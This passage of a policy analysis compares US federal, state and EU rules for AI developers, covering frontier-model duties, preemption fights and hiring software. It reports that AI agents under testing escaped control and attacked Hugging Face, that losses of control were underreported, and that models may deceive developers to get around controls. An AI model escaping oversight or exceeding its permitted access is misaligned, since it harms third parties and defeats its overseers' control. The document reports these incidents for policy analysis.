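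The accord has since gained a little legal weight. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Prosecutors consider such programmes when deciding whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the nine-page memo cites the accord and calls for rigorous internal controls that detect problems quickly. A company that ignored the guidance might therefore fare worse in a criminal case. But prosecutors must first have a possible crime to investigate, and the department says it will not act as a "general regulator" of AI. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department had set up a task force in November to coordinate its criminal and civil cases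 involving AI. Like the guidance, the task force deals with enforcement of existing law after the fact.

The administration has been warier of making promises to other governments. In February 2025 it declined to sign the Paris summit declaration, which called for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and safe. France, Canada and China signed it. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation. That November the United States did not join the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

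The administration's refusal to sign the declaration in 2025 is decent evidence of its thinking, because the declaration was not binding and signing would have had few consequences. It is weaker evidence of a simple transatlantic divide, since the United Kingdom also declined to sign.

### "Super Intelligence" in federal documents

On the day of the accord Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order adopts the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. The new term therefore includes spam filters, whereas researchers and companies usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people in almost every field. When the Justice Department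 promises to prosecute "SI misconduct", it means misconduct involving any AI.

Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term. The law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the order changes the federal vocabulary but not which technologies federal law covers. The coverage could change, because the order also requires Kratsios to propose a new statutory definition to Congress.

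Agencies have mostly complied, but unevenly. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that used both terms and a list of Energy Department projects in which half the entries still included "AI". Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "AI". The new term can also change the meaning of policy proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a ban on superintelligence, which in the new federal vocabulary would mean a ban on all AI, and he does not want that.

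The White House said it changed the term because the new one better captured the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities". In December, though, Trump said that AI "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

### More attention to danger, no more compulsion

One of two competing readings of 2026 is that the administration moved towards safety once the danger became concrete. WIRED called the June order the first major directive on AI regulation of Trump's second term. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) also described a change of approach after Mythos, but noted that the order involved less oversight than the May draft. The vice president had mocked "hand-wringing about safety", yet officials were discussing licences for AI models, and by September the president had got the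 heads of rival companies to promise outside audits.

CSIS takes the opposite view, that those who want AI developed as fast as possible "still rule the roost". It says the administration had to be seen to act on Mythos but did not much want to regulate. The duties that federal measures place on developers support this view.

| Date | Federal measure | Duty on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's order on AI | Report safety tests of the most powerful models, until January 2025 |
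| January 2025 | Trump's order on AI "dominance" | None |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | None |
| July 2025 | Order on ideological bias | A condition for selling models to the government |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | None |
| June 2026 | Order on AI and cybersecurity | None; developers may share models early |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | None in law; six companies made promises |
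| September 2026 | Order on the term "Super Intelligence" | None |
| December 2026 | Justice Department guidance | None new; existing criminal law applies |

The only binding condition from Trump's own term concerns political bias in AI models. A July 2025 order bars federal agencies from using AI with "ideological biases or social agendas", so it affects developers only when they supply those agencies.

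The events of May are the best evidence of Washington's aims, because the president had to choose between security officials, who wanted a long period to examine new models, and technology executives, who objected. He cut the period by two-thirds and ruled out using the order to introduce licences. EU lawmakers faced a similar choice when companies asked them to postpone the high-risk rules, and they too gave companies much of what they wanted. But they only delayed a duty that remains in law, while Washington declined to create one.

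The administration denies that it had to choose between innovation and security. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House fact sheet on the June order, it claimed to "strike the right balance between innovation and national security" and contrasted this with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, welcomed the order but said the government needed the power to block dangerous releases, according to CGTN (2026). The order did not grant that power. The administration now pays much more attention to AI's risks but is no more willing to compel companies to address them.

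### Whether a security review is safety regulation

If developers accepted every invitation in the June order, people would be safer, whether or not that amounts to regulating AI for safety. A hospital or local bank could protect its patients or customers by using a powerful model to find the holes in its network before criminals get similar tools. Attacks on critical infrastructure are also among the catastrophic risks that safety researchers worry about most.

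But the review covers a small part of what people mean by safety. The classified tests measure hacking ability, and the order does not extend them to biological weapons or to models that escape human control. The review also does not cover chatbots that harm teenagers or software that rejects job applicants unfairly. If the testers find something alarming, they can warn the developer and help others prepare, but the developer decides whether to release the model.

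The review also gives the government early access that it can use to strengthen its own systems, and the order's goals include protecting American intellectual property from adversaries and cultivating advanced AI capabilities. A safety regulator would normally ask whether a product is fit to release, whereas the June order mostly helps the government and its partners prepare for a release the developer has already planned. It is therefore closer to civil defence than to product regulation, although civil defence can also save lives.

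The comparison with Europe is therefore uneven, because the AI Act exempts national-security uses while the June order deals almost entirely with them. Federal policy contains almost nothing on consumer protection and rights, but it is active on security, where it relies on voluntary cooperation. The AI Act's separate duties for developers of the most powerful models cover some of the same risks, and those duties are compulsory.

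### The fight to override the states

The administration has been much less patient with state governments than with companies. Its attempts to preempt state AI laws are the clearest evidence of what it wants, but Congress has repeatedly refused to support them.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to keep a version of the moratorium in the Senate, but on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin overstates the consensus, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. Still, the Republican-controlled Senate had refused to block state AI rules without replacing them. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who proposed the removal, did not oppose a national standard in principle and later drafted one.

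Republican leaders tried again that November, this time hoping to use the annual defence bill, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. The attempt also failed. In December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It asked his advisers to draft legislation but exempted child-safety laws from it.

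Since an order cannot override state law by itself, this one gave several agencies tasks meant to put pressure on the states. The Justice Department would sue over laws it considered unconstitutional. The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose access to money left over from a federal programme for building broadband networks. The Federal Trade Commission would explain when federal rules against deception displace state AI laws, and the Federal Communications Commission would consider a national standard for disclosures about AI models that would override state laws.

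Little of this happened on time. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, found that only the Justice Department had met the March deadline. By late June the Commerce Department had published neither its list nor its funding conditions, and this delay also held up the communications commission. The trade commission's statement was more than two months late. Jung works for TechFreedom, a technology policy group, and thinks federal authority over AI rests on sound policy and constitutional law, so he had no reason to understate the order's success.

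The Justice Department did get one result, in Colorado. On 9 April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, the state law that most resembled the EU's. Two weeks later the department joined the case against the state, and on the same day Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement. A federal court then blocked enforcement completely. Weeks later the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one.

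Colorado's legislators found a European-style law hard to sustain, but they abandoned it while the federal government and a large AI company were challenging it in court. The episode is weaker evidence of how the Justice Department's arguments would fare elsewhere, because Colorado had already stopped defending enforcement when the judge acted. Jung pointed out that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time, and that the department would find it harder to bring cases without a company like xAI.

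The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025, and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about presidents but slightly overstates the limits on agencies, whose rules can override state law when Congress has given them power over the subject. But Congress has passed no law that clearly gives any agency general power over AI models.

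### Bargaining in Congress

In March 2026 the White House went back to Congress with a legislative framework, asking for a law to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". It wanted no new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Three approaches competed over the following months.

Blackburn's draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would override state laws that conflict with it. A bill from the Republican Todd Young and the Democrat Maria Cantwell would instead make CAISI permanent and have it help agencies write voluntary best practices. Jung thinks that could let federal agencies fill the whole field and so implicitly displace state law. This seems doubtful, since a company can usually follow both voluntary advice and a state law.

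The third approach came closest to a bargain. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would impose federal duties on developers of frontier models and, for three years, preempt state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people sell and use AI and enforce laws that apply to everyone, such as those on fraud. California, for example, could keep regulating companion chatbots but would have to suspend rules aimed at how developers build the underlying models.

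Some critics thought the compromise gave away too much. An AI safety group complained that the plan did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for "productive dialogue", and one of its leaders, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, denounced any attempt to override the states. Even Anthropic, which would have to comply with the resulting rules, argued for reading preemption narrowly and resolving doubts in the states' favour.

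The White House and the sponsors of this draft both call for one national standard, but the White House would remove state duties without adding a regulator, while Obernolte and Trahan would replace some state duties with federal ones. Only the White House's version is clearly innovation-first, and Congress has passed neither. Meanwhile, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were regulating AI more, not less, six months after Trump's order.

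### After the midterms

By September 2026 members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI development, though McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, warned that they might not act quickly. On 3 November the Democrats won both houses, and they take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith, Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive but think the new Congress could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties with Europe. They also link the election to a $2.5 trillion fall in the value of technology shares in the days after the vote. Share prices move for many reasons, though, and the sell-off is better evidence of what investors fear than of what Congress will pass.

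Democratic control makes a White House-style override of state laws much less likely, but Democrats disagree about what they want instead. Trahan was willing to trade three years of preemption for federal rules, Foushee was not, and Sanders wants Congress to pause advanced AI. Some Republicans have also turned against the administration's hands-off approach, according to Smalley, so a stricter federal law could win votes from both parties.

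Until January 2029, such a law would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. He wants a national standard badly enough that he might accept some duties on developers to get one, and a Democratic Congress could demand them. If the two sides cannot agree, the invitations and promises of 2026 will remain the federal policy, and the states will keep writing most of the binding rules for AI companies.

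## One frontier model under both systems

The states that Trump wants to override and the EU have both written rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models. The EU's rules are in a part of the AI Act that the AI Omnibus left on schedule. A frontier model allows the most direct comparison of the two systems because its developer has to obey both.

Suppose the company is based in San Francisco, has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations. It wants to offer the model in early 2027 to customers in the EU, California, New York and Illinois.

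### Which models count

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may add models that used less computing. The three states set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and apply their main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The company in this example exceeds all of these thresholds, but a start-up that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's full duties and none of the states'.

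California was the first state to act. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed a milder successor, SB 53, in September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it applies from 1 January 2027. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in spring 2026, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, counts it among the enacted laws. New York and Illinois took much of their framework from California, according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report.

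### Before release

The European duties start while the company is still developing the model. It has to tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will cross the threshold. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the systemic risks it finds, protect the model against theft and keep track of serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names the main dangers, including help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

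The AI Act states these duties in a few broad sentences. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs this voluntary code agrees to write a safety framework that sets in advance how much risk it will accept. It then tests the model against that framework, usually with outside evaluators, and sends the AI Office a report justifying the release.

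Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. A company that stays out has the same legal duties but must prove compliance in some other way. It can also expect more requests for information, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

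California also requires a safety framework, but the company has to publish it. The framework must explain how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also cover the company's own use of the model before release, and the company regularly sends the state's emergency office a summary of its assessments of that risk. New York and Illinois have much the same requirements, and large developers there must also file ownership and business information with the state.

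None of the four governments can stop the release at this stage. The AI Office receives the company's report but does not approve it. New York came closest to having a veto. Its legislature passed a bill in 2025 that barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated that clause out of the final law. Under the June 2026 federal order, early government access to the model is voluntary.

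Yet the federal government did force a frontier model off the market. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed that order, his administration used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its new model, Fable 5. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not easily check the nationality of every user, so in practice it had to withdraw the model for everyone. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called this a de facto licensing regime, created without due process for the company and on a legal basis that courts might not accept. Anthropic was selling Fable models to the public again by the autumn.

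The episode is a large exception to the federal habit of asking companies instead of ordering them, and it fits badly with the idea of an innovation-first America. In a similar European case in 2023, Italy's data protection authority cited privacy law to make OpenAI suspend ChatGPT in the country for about a month. In both cases, officials who wanted to act quickly used laws not written for AI. Developers can read the AI Act or SB 53 in advance, but they have little chance to prepare for interventions like these.

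### On the day of release

The EU requires the company to have technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training content by release day. Most of the other information the EU requires goes to the AI Office or to businesses that build on the model. The states require a public transparency report covering the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it, the results of risk assessments and the role outsiders played in them.

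Europe therefore relies mainly on a regulator that can read confidential material, while the states rely mainly on journalists, researchers and rival companies reading what developers publish. Ziosi explains the reasoning behind SB 53 this way. AI changes so fast that early rules may be wrong, but waiting may leave people exposed, so California makes companies produce evidence that later laws can use.

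The weakness of California's method is that a company can publish a document without disclosing much. Bullock gives the example of xAI, whose framework complies with SB 53 but describes its safety practices in little detail. California has no realistic way to demand more. Companies can also reduce their legal risk by making less detailed promises, because they can be penalized for failing to follow their own frameworks, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

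In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog that monitors AI companies, tried to use the provision by accusing OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". In September the group accused OpenAI again, this time of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outside groups can draw attention to a possible breach, but only the attorney general can seek the penalty.

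Illinois tries to solve this problem with independent audits, which neither California nor New York requires. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock thinks the audit rules are well designed, but he expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. He doubts that a state government has the staff to prevent this, and SB 315 gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors.

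### After an incident

Suppose that, a month after release, the model breaks into another company's servers. The developer now has several clocks running.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on severity | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Routine outside check | AI Office, and usually outside evaluators under the Code | None | None | Independent audit |
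| Power to withdraw the model | AI Office | None without a court | None without a court | None without a court |
| Highest penalty | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $3 million per repeat violation | $3 million per repeat violation |

The deadlines apply only to events that count as incidents, and a serious attack in July 2026 did not count under SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for about two and a half days.

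SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. The law also covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

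*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. The request may have been sincere, but it also suited OpenAI, which faced scrutiny over its incidents and would prefer its rivals to face the same reporting rules.

The AI Act might not have covered the attack either. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, although signatories to the Code are expected to manage risks during development. The AI Office could not have compelled anything anyway, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August.

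Today the AI Office can do much more than any American state. It can demand documents and, if those are insufficient, have independent experts examine the model, including its source code. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. A developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. The Commission can also fine developers directly, which avoids the delays that arise when 27 national authorities enforce a law, as with the GDPR.

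The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its "first tool of choice" and says this did not change in August. The Commission reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the EU's data protection board and its fundamental rights agency have called for strong enforcement. The firm also notes that developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission has nothing to enforce yet for some older models.

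The AI Office does not appear to have fined any developer so far, but four months is a short time. The European method is also hard to judge because the Office could use dialogue to persuade a company to change a model or delay a dangerous release without anyone outside hearing of it.

### What a breach could cost

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3 percent is €600 million. The alternative figure of €15 million is higher only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The same ceiling applies if the company refuses to hand over information or to let the Office examine the model.

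The state maximums are far below the European ceiling of €600 million. Leaving exchange rates aside, California would have to prove 600 separate violations, each deserving the full $1 million, to match it. New York can ask for $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so it would need to prove about 200. An earlier version of California's bill had a maximum of $10 million, which lawmakers cut to $1 million.

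A company's lawyers consider how likely a penalty is as well as its maximum size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of paying €600 million costs a company €600,000 on average, while an even chance of paying $3 million costs it $1.5 million. A smaller penalty can therefore deter more if the state is much more likely to impose it.

European regulators rarely impose fines near the legal maximum. The largest fine under the GDPR is the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023, a little over a quarter of the maximum of 4 percent of turnover. The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is the closest guide to how the AI Office might enforce the AI Act, since the Commission enforces both laws directly. Christoph notes that the Commission's early proceedings under the Digital Services Act produced no fines in their first year. It opened a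 case against X, Elon Musk's social network, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later.

Christoph still thinks those early proceedings changed how platforms behaved, because companies saw that the Commission would investigate them. He is less confident about the AI Office, which has a small unit for the most powerful models and few qualified evaluators to call on. He cites a report from the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. Unlike a state attorney general, the Commission also has to weigh American anger at any large fine on an American company.

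### California takes OpenAI to court

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Neither was written with AI in mind, and the nuisance provision dates from 1872.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control while knowing that its test environment was flawed. He also alleges that it had removed the safeguards it builds into public models and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The company has since admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua's *California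 sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

No court has tested these claims yet. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The company also says it has published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

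The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. If the judge counted every loss of control as one violation, the penalties for 80 of them would total $400,000 across both entities, which is trivial for OpenAI. But the judge might count differently. In 2022 a California appeals court approved $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication, under the same law and a companion law on false advertising. If Bonta could show that OpenAI's safety claims deceived a million Californians, and the judge counted each person deceived as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each entity.

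The court orders he wants matter more than the likely penalty. He is asking the judge to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices, give up the profits it made from them and remove the danger to the public. A judge could in principle impose stricter conditions on OpenAI's testing than SB 53 or the AI Act does, and the court would enforce them.

The case also shows the usual weakness of after-the-fact enforcement, because Bonta could act only once the agents had attacked somebody. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. The AI Office could punish an inadequate answer to its questions with a fine of up to 3 percent of turnover, while a state attorney general normally has to ask a judge to enforce a subpoena.

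Still, California sued about two months after opening an investigation. In its complaint, the state describes itself as a hub of the industry and accuses a leading AI company of putting growth ahead of safety. The lawsuit is hard to reconcile with an innovation-first America, unless "America" means only the federal government.

States other than California are pressing OpenAI for answers about the breach. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15, and Dave Sunday, who announced it, is a Republican. Four advocacy groups have also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order but no penalties, which private plaintiffs cannot claim under that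 law. The groups must also show that they lost money or property themselves, which may be harder than proving that the incidents happened.

### What a federal law would add

The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would turn much of SB 53 into federal law. Bullock found that some of its transparency provisions copy California's almost word for word. Its most ambitious provisions address weaknesses in the state laws. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer comply with a cursory one. CAISI would get $100 million a year and become a regulator that licenses auditors, revokes their licences and sets rules on conflicts of interest. The company in this example would have to hire a licensed auditor every six months, and CAISI could order an extra audit after an incident.

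An incident would also no longer have to cause harm before the company had to report it. However, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, notes that the draft leaves out one case the states include, in which a model deceives its developer to escape control.

Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continues, so a single breach that lasted a year could cost $365 million. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this may be more lenient than California's maximum in some cases, though it looks far tougher. The draft appears to cap a continuing violation at $1 million a day, while the state laws have no clear cap like this. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop a violation.

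Bullock's main worry about enforcement is that a developer could hire the auditor, hand over its records and then ignore the findings. CAISI could punish a company for obstructing an audit, but it is unclear whether it could punish one for inadequate safeguards. He considers the draft the best federal framework anyone has proposed, but he thinks Congress should not pass it as written because its three-year override of state laws on AI development is too broad. Under the draft, the company would face one American regime instead of three and would have 15 days to report most incidents, rather than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow.

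### Whether the stricter rule spreads

Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way European rules can govern companies far outside Europe. A company that has to meet a strict standard to sell in the EU may apply it everywhere if making two versions of a product costs more than making one. Other governments may then copy the rule, partly because their own companies already follow it. In complaining that the AI Act imposes costs on American firms, Nagrath assumes that at least the first of these steps happens.

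Frontier models fit this effect only in part. Training a model costs so much that no company would train a separate one for Europe, and if a European duty leads it to find and fix a dangerous ability, Americans get the safer model too. But a company can easily meet much of what the rules require differently in each territory. It can send a confidential report to Brussels and publish a shorter one in California. It can also keep a model or feature out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld the licence for its new image-reading Llama models from European companies.

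Which rules are stricter is also unclear. The EU has the lower compute threshold and the power to withdraw a model. California makes companies publish more, New York and Illinois set a shorter deadline than the EU for reporting most incidents, and only Illinois requires an audit by law. A sensible compliance department would combine the toughest European and American requirements into one global standard.

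Company behavior gives mixed evidence for the Brussels effect. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they followed federal or international frameworks, such as the EU's Code. This is roughly what the effect predicts, since a company already bound by one standard wanted to use it elsewhere. The blogger nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, instead saw the request as regulatory arbitrage, an attempt to escape California's law through a more convenient regime. California did not grant the broad exemption. xAI's case is less encouraging for Brussels, because the company accepted the Code's safety chapter but still published only a cursory framework for California. It may have told the AI Office more, but Americans did not benefit from any added openness.

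By 2026 there were good reasons to doubt that other governments were copying Europe. Colorado had dropped its European-style law, and the EU had postponed its own high-risk rules. Among laws on frontier models, California's was the one that spread to New York, Illinois and the federal draft. Christoph adds that foreign regulators are watching the AI Office's first months and are less likely to build on its work if it produces only paperwork.

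The Code and SB 53 may be similar largely because both drew on existing industry practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own safety frameworks before either text existed, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to write them. European and Californian drafters then turned that practice into duties. A company that uses one framework in both places may therefore be following a standard that the industry largely set for itself, to which the two governments mainly added the power to punish a company for abandoning it.

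## Hiring tools, chatbots and fake intimate images under both systems

Few people will deal directly with the developer of a frontier model. Far more will apply for a job through software that ranks them or have a child who confides in a chatbot, and some will find their face in a fake nude image made by a stranger. Whether Europe or the United States is stricter depends on the use, and for hiring it also depends on the American city.

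### One vacancy in four cities

Suppose that in December 2026 a hotel chain advertises the same job in Paris, New York City, Denver and Dallas, and 1,000 people apply in each city. The chain has bought software that scores every application. Recruiters read the 50 highest-scoring applications in each city, and the chain rejects the other 950 applicants without human review.

The AI Act treats software that ranks job candidates as high-risk, as Nannini and colleagues note. The AI Omnibus postponed the duties for such software until December 2027, but one of the Act's bans already applies, so the software may not score applicants on emotions it infers from a video interview. Apart from that ban, the Paris hotel is mainly subject to older laws for now.

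The most important is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. There are exceptions, including one for decisions necessary to enter into a contract. Europe's data-protection authorities accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to make a shortlist, but a hotel with 1,000 applications has a weaker case for using this exception. Even if an exception for contracts or consent applies, a rejected applicant can give her side, contest the result and demand that a person look at her application. The hotel must also assess the risks to applicants before it starts using the software, so Europe regulates hiring tools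 before they are used even while the AI Act's own rules are on hold.

The hotel might try to get around Article 22 by having a recruiter click "reject" 950 times. A 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice makes that harder. A German woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA said it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a hiring score could count as the decision when recruiters nearly always follow it. But the case concerned credit, and it leaves open how heavily recruiters must rely on a score for it to count.

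French labour law also requires employers to tell applicants in advance about their selection methods. A rejected applicant who sues for discrimination only has to present facts that suggest it, and the employer must then show that it had legitimate reasons for its decision.

European authorities have used the rules on automated decisions against employers, mostly in app-based work. Italy's data-protection authority fined Foodinho, a subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million in 2021 and €5 million in 2024, partly over software that managed its couriers. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court ruled against Uber over largely automated decisions to close drivers' accounts. Hiring software raises similar issues, but these cases do not establish how regulators would treat a shortlist produced by software.

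New York City has the most specific rule of the four. Since July 2023 the city has required employers that use such software to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants at least ten business days before using it. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and racial groups. If 500 men and 500 women apply to the hotel and the software shortlists 30 men and 20 women, the selection rates are 6 percent and 4 percent, and the women's "impact ratio" is 4 divided by 6, or 0.67. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city sets no minimum, so the hotel could publish 0.67 and keep using the software, though anyone who sued could use the result as evidence.

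The city's law is weaker in practice than it sounds. It does not cover age or disability, fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and employers judge for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough for the law to apply. Researchers led by a team at Cornell University checked 391 employers in the law's first year and found only 18 had posted an audit. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had received two complaints in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while the comptroller's auditors found 17 possible breaches in the same group.

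No AI law governs the hotel's software in Denver this month. Colorado has replaced its European-style AI law with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains, but still requires companies to keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

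What remains of the law could still change how the hotel treats the 950. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the law covers software that helps to "make, guide or assist" a decision, provided its influence is more than trivial. That threshold is lower than Article 22's "solely" and probably lower than the SCHUFA test. The hotel will have to tell applicants that it uses such software, then give each person it rejects a plain-language account of the software's role and a chance to correct wrong data. For most of 2027, applicants in Denver will have rights under an AI-specific law, while the AI Act's rules on hiring software will not yet apply.

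Enforcement will probably be light at first. The state's law department has told businesses that the attorney general will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adapt. Crenshaw (2026), writing on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that this promise is not binding and asked for a grace period of at least twelve months. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that the law is too weak because it exempts many of the industries most likely to use this software, and because only the attorney general can enforce it, so individuals cannot sue.

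Dallas is the easiest of the four cities for the hotel. Texas's AI law prohibits discriminatory software only when the discrimination is intended, so it does not prohibit software that the hotel uses just to save its recruiters' time. The law does not require private employers to tell applicants about the software, and it overrides city rules on AI, so Dallas could not require audits as New York does.

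| City | Rules aimed at automated decisions or AI, December 2026 | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | Limits on solely automated decisions, with human review; risk assessment | Applicants and the data-protection authority |
| New York City | Yearly bias audit, published summary, notice to applicants | The city |
| Denver | None until 1 January 2027 | Nobody yet |
| Dallas | Ban on AI intended to discriminate unlawfully | The Texas attorney general |

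### The lawsuit that covers three of the four

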